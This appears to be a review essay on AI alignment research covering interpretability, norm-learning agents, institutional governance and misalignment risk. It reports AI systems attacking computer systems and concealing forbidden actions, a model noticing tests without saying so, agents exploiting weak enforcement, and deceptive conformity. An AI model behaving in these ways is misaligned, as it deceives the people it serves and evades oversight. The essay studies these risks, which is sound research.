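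Ordinary training can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on good health advice. After 35 short training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. It was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

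As with people, the answer depends on what we compare. If two versions of a model receive the same instructions and only one recommends robbing a bank, the difference comes from their weights. If one version behaves well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, its weights haven't changed, so the difference must come from what it was reading or from chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random.

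### From full explanation to nearer uses

For many purposes a lever or a gauge is enough, and the field has been moving towards such tools. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Lindsey gives several reasons why safety work can't wait for one:

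- Developers need to understand misconduct now, catch it as it happens and predict how training will affect a model.
- Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what influenced the model's decision, which its output may not reveal.

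One of the newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have captured. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model registered that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answers. Because the training doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

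Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata, however, is still hopeful about full explanation, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. One well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and such cases convinced many people that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design and weak tools for studying it, and reports that most neurons can now be understood even in very large models. If so, researchers could study a model's neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. They would still have to work out how thousands of understandable neurons combine to make a model honest.

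## Proposals to align AI through norms and institutions

Even if researchers could trace what makes a model honest, they would still have to decide what it should value. Developers mostly start by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give the kind they prefer more often. Some developers also write a set of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

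Hadfield objects that both methods treat values as data that developers can collect from people's heads or from documents. If values are products of social processes, as she argues, a model trained this way learns the results up to a certain date but nothing about the process. Her example is an image generator that has learned not to draw only white men and applies that rule to a picture of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know not to do this, or would ask what the picture was for.

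She is equally doubtful about written principles. Phrases such as "due process" are vague because a constitution has to last. Courts give them a definite meaning, using rules about what evidence counts, who may argue a case and how nine judges settle a disagreement. A developer that trains a model on a constitution supplies the text but no court to interpret it. The developer could reply that its own staff act as the court whenever they correct the model's behaviour, but the public didn't choose those staff and can't replace them.

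### Normative competence

In a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose building AI agents that can learn a group's rules when they join it, as people do when they move abroad. An agent with this ability, which they call normative competence, detects social sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them and adjusts its later behaviour. Sanctions include mockery, criticism and exclusion as well as fines.

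A competent agent also has to find out whose judgements the group follows. Suppose a village council allows work on Sundays and the priest condemns it. If the villagers shun people who work on Sundays, the priest is the authority on this matter.

The paper distinguishes competence from compliance. A competent agent does nearly as well for itself as one that knew the rules from the start, counting sanctions as losses. A compliant agent keeps to the rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. The paper measures compliance by "sanction regret", which in essence is

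sanction regret = the agent's punishable acts − the punishable acts of an agent that follows the group's equilibrium

with later acts counting for less. Suppose a purchasing agent can gain $100 by padding an invoice, and auditors catch 1% of padded invoices and fine the agent $1,000 for each. Padding then brings in $90 on average. An agent that pads 200 invoices gains about $18,000 and, ignoring the discount for later acts, has a sanction regret of 200. It may be extremely competent, since it has judged the auditors correctly. An honest agent has a sanction regret of zero and earns less.

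### Experiments with newcomers

Researchers have tested competence by placing an AI agent in a group whose rules it doesn't know. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave the newcomer a component for learning norms. In one experiment, an institution told everyone to pick apples, but the other agents ignored it and criticised apple-picking. With five other agents present, the newcomer with the module almost stopped picking apples, while a newcomer without it continued. With only one other agent to criticise it, the newcomer with the module also made mistakes. When the group followed the institution, the newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time.

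Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tried less obvious rules. A small language model joined two others that were answering difficult exam questions. Those two shared their reasoning only with models that followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and otherwise replied "No response." The rules were silly in Hadfield's sense, so the newcomer couldn't know them from its training. But it had a reason to learn them, because the others' reasoning improved its answers.

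A newcomer that only had a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. Modules that edited its messages to fit the group's rules helped considerably, though results varied by type of rule. But the modules didn't reliably distinguish rules from habits. The newcomers also copied individual members' quirks that nobody enforced, and the better they followed the real rule, the more quirks they copied.

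The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Skipping the sonnet would have been sensible, but accuracy and rule-following fell for nearly all the newcomers, and both fell by more than half with the model that had worked best in the modules. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when they lose something by it.

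Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, got better results from stronger models. In their test, a newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place such as a café, where it might have to order at the counter and then leave. A hidden rule governs where agents may go, when they may move, how they queue or who may use which seats. Whenever an agent breaks the rule, a red X marks that agent for everyone to see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so the newcomer can't succeed by luck if it ignores the rule.

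| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it overstates how well a typical person does because it uses only the best performance on each of 25 rules. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since they show that the model could usually follow a rule once it knew it and that its main difficulty was learning the rule.

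The models learned mostly from their own violations. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but revised this belief only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. An agent that has to break each rule to learn it would be poorly suited to a hospital, where violations can harm patients.

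Li and colleagues also gave all the other agents a harmless habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues tried this only with the eight rules that the model had already mastered, and a red X is much easier to interpret than silence. After fine-tuning on some rules, a small model improved from 0% to at most 13.7% on similar new ones, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

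### Institutions that AI agents can consult

Competence is of limited use when the rules are unclear. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large shop. A local politician asks it to drop a supplier who opposed her re-election, and another supplier offers to send money to the agent's crypto wallet. The shop's owner can't foresee every such case. People usually rely on laws and norms to fill gaps in their instructions, but those laws and norms also have gaps.

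The paper proposes filling these gaps with new bodies called Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries, selected by democratic procedures rather than by AI developers, would write the standards and produce training examples. An agent facing an unclear case could send a question while it worked, and a jury, or a program that predicts what a jury would decide, would answer. The authorities that now certify websites could also certify agents' conduct, and existing reputation systems could record it.

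This would give a constitution the interpreters that Hadfield finds missing. It would also depend heavily on the prediction program, because human juries couldn't answer millions of questions a day. The paper proposes checking the predictions regularly against real juries, but an agent seeking permission might learn to describe its cases in whatever way produces a prediction of approval.

After Hadfield's talk, an audience member worried that institutions would lose their connection to people once AI agents did much of the work. Hadfield replied that agents can be aligned with human institutions without voting, judging or sitting on juries. She conceded that companies, which are also artificial persons in law, have gained too much influence over American politics. Her reply is only partly convincing, because the paper also proposes that AI agents help enforce norms, for example by refusing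 to deal with lawbreakers. Without that enforcement, people would have less reason to behave well as AI agents replaced human trading partners. If norms depend on what a group punishes, as Hadfield holds, agents that do much of the punishing will influence the norms even without a vote.

### Appropriateness, thick values and aspirations

Researchers at Google DeepMind share Hadfield's doubts about extracting values but explain norms differently. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics. They would ask the older question "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They argue that an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting and keep adapting as norms change, that communities should be able to adapt it, and that many overlapping authorities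 should govern it. They expect some misalignment to remain whatever developers do, and want to prevent it from causing violent conflict.

Hadfield's theory assumes agents that pursue their own goals and avoid punishment because it sets back those goals. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) does without such goals. It models a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture and continues a pattern by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. Punishment matters because it influences which patterns people learn. This account fits language models well, and may explain why Wynn and colleagues' newcomers copied sonnets. It is less clear that the account fits people, since even children copy more selectively when they lose something by copying.

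Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, object that Leibo's group reduces norms to sanctions on individuals. Organisations also shape values, as AI companies do when they decide whose ratings to collect and how to settle disagreements between raters.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that an AI system can serve a company perfectly and still harm people if the company's goals are bad. For example, someone joins a social network to feel close to friends, but the software measures engagement, the company counts daily users and investors look at quarterly revenue, so nobody tracks whether the person feels closer to friends. The researchers want to align AI and institutions at the same time, using "thick models of value" that record why something matters to a person. Such a model should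 be able to distinguish a wish for companionship from compulsive scrolling, which look the same in a record of someone's choices.

Unlike Hadfield, Edelman and colleagues think that better descriptions of values can solve much of the problem. They say their approach doesn't impose a particular idea of the good life, but somebody has to decide which wishes count as values and which as compulsions. They also say it is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

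Kazeev and Phan agree with Hadfield that values and institutions sustain each other, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Where officials are corrupt, people have good reason to favour relatives, which in turn keeps officials corrupt. An AI that adapted to such a place would help people continue these practices. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose aligning AI with what people aspire to. The AI should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Local preferences would still decide matters such as language, customs and the balance between growth and conservation.

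### When the local norm is bad

The proposals differ, for example, on what an AI agent should do when it applies for building permits in a town where officials expect bribes and nobody enforces the law against bribery.

A merely competent agent would pay the bribe, because nobody punishes bribery and refusing means waiting. Whether a compliant agent would pay depends on whether the group's real standard is the law or the custom. Hadfield and her colleagues would like a democratically controlled institution to decide which it is. That helps if the town has such an institution and its members don't take bribes. Leibo and colleagues want several authorities, so a national court might overrule local practice. Edelman and colleagues would look at what residents care about, and might find that most hate the custom. Kazeev and Phan's agent would refuse even if everyone in town paid.

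The possibility that people hate what they all do matters for Kazeev and Phan's own evidence. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs through connections was common, but people can say this without approving of it. Another result comes closer to showing approval, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable. An agent that infers norms from behaviour alone could easily confuse a practice that people accept with one that they endure.

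Critics could say that Kazeev and Phan's fixed standards are just the values of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan reply that each standard can be tested without asking what the population prefers. An observer can check statements against the facts and check whether officials apply a rule predictably. This is good reason to think the standards are measurable, but it doesn't show that they should outrank loyalty or piety. Kazeev and Phan admit that their choice of standards comes from a tradition, and add that AI developers have already largely accepted it. They also admit that customers may abandon an assistant stricter than themselves, so in practice Kazeev and Phan would settle for one somewhat more honest than the society around it.

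An AI that stays honest where everyone rewards dishonesty can't get its honesty from local enforcement. It needs something like an internalised value.

### Competence without caring

It is also possible to read norms well without caring about the people they protect. A skilled fraudster, for example, knows exactly what a bank's staff find normal. Wynn and colleagues warn that AI systems that read norms better could more easily conform deceptively and manipulate online groups.

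Hadfield and her co-authors recognise the gap, so they define compliance separately. But sanction regret measures compliance and doesn't produce it, and calculating it requires detecting the violations that enforcement missed. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper also says that AI agents will need to see how a stable social order serves their own goals. That works for agents that depend on the order, but by the balance-of-power argument it would work much less well for an agent that no longer needed people's cooperation.

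Steven Byrnes accepts that equilibria help explain human cultures. He thinks they might also help in a future with very capable AI, if at least some of the AIs care about people for their own sake. But equilibria wouldn't make indifferent AIs start to care. Suppose an AI agent could gain 10 by diverting a town's water to cool its computers. If 20 other agents care about the townspeople and would each fine it 1, the agent would lose more than it gained, so it has reason to leave the water alone even if it has no interest in the town. If none of the agents cares, they could keep order among themselves under rules that let them take the town's water.

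Hadfield could answer that people can impose the fines, but they can do so only if they notice the violation and have the power to penalize it. Her proposal is therefore most useful while AI agents still need contracts, customers and permission to operate, and it could make that period safer. It gives less reason for confidence about what happens after that.

Byrnes also thinks that people adopt the habits of those they admire because inborn drives make them want to, whereas language models learn culture by predicting text. He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate human writing. But he expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and eventually expects a change to systems that don't imitate people at all. If he is right, the good behavior of today's models is only weak evidence that their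 successors will behave well.

### Why the source of good conduct matters

In a paper published by the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris and colleagues point out that people are already delegating important tasks to AI agents that work fast, at great scale and in ways that are hard to follow. Since norms and institutions don't yet constrain these agents as they do people, controlling them depends more on human supervisors, who have limited attention, biased judgement and often too little expertise to check an answer. A jury that ruled on AI conduct would have the same weaknesses.

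*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, which covers three catastrophic threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical or biological weapons. A clean record on misalignment is hard to interpret.

A model may go a year without causing a catastrophe because it wasn't able to, because monitors stopped it, or because it had the chance and didn't take it. The year's record would look the same in all three cases, even though the outlook for the next year would be very different. Protection that comes from limited ability shrinks with each more capable model. Monitoring can last longer if it improves as quickly as the models do. Good values could in principle protect people even where monitoring fails, but they would have to withstand larger temptations than before.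 In the leadership experiment, most of the students who gained power broke a norm they had endorsed.

As agents gain normative competence, they will get better at recognizing both what a group punishes and what it fails to punish. Li and colleagues' café can't show how an agent would use knowledge of what goes unpunished, because every violation there brings an immediate public penalty. Researchers could learn more by teaching a newcomer a rule that protects others, such as not taking their food, and then checking whether it follows the rule when no one is watching.
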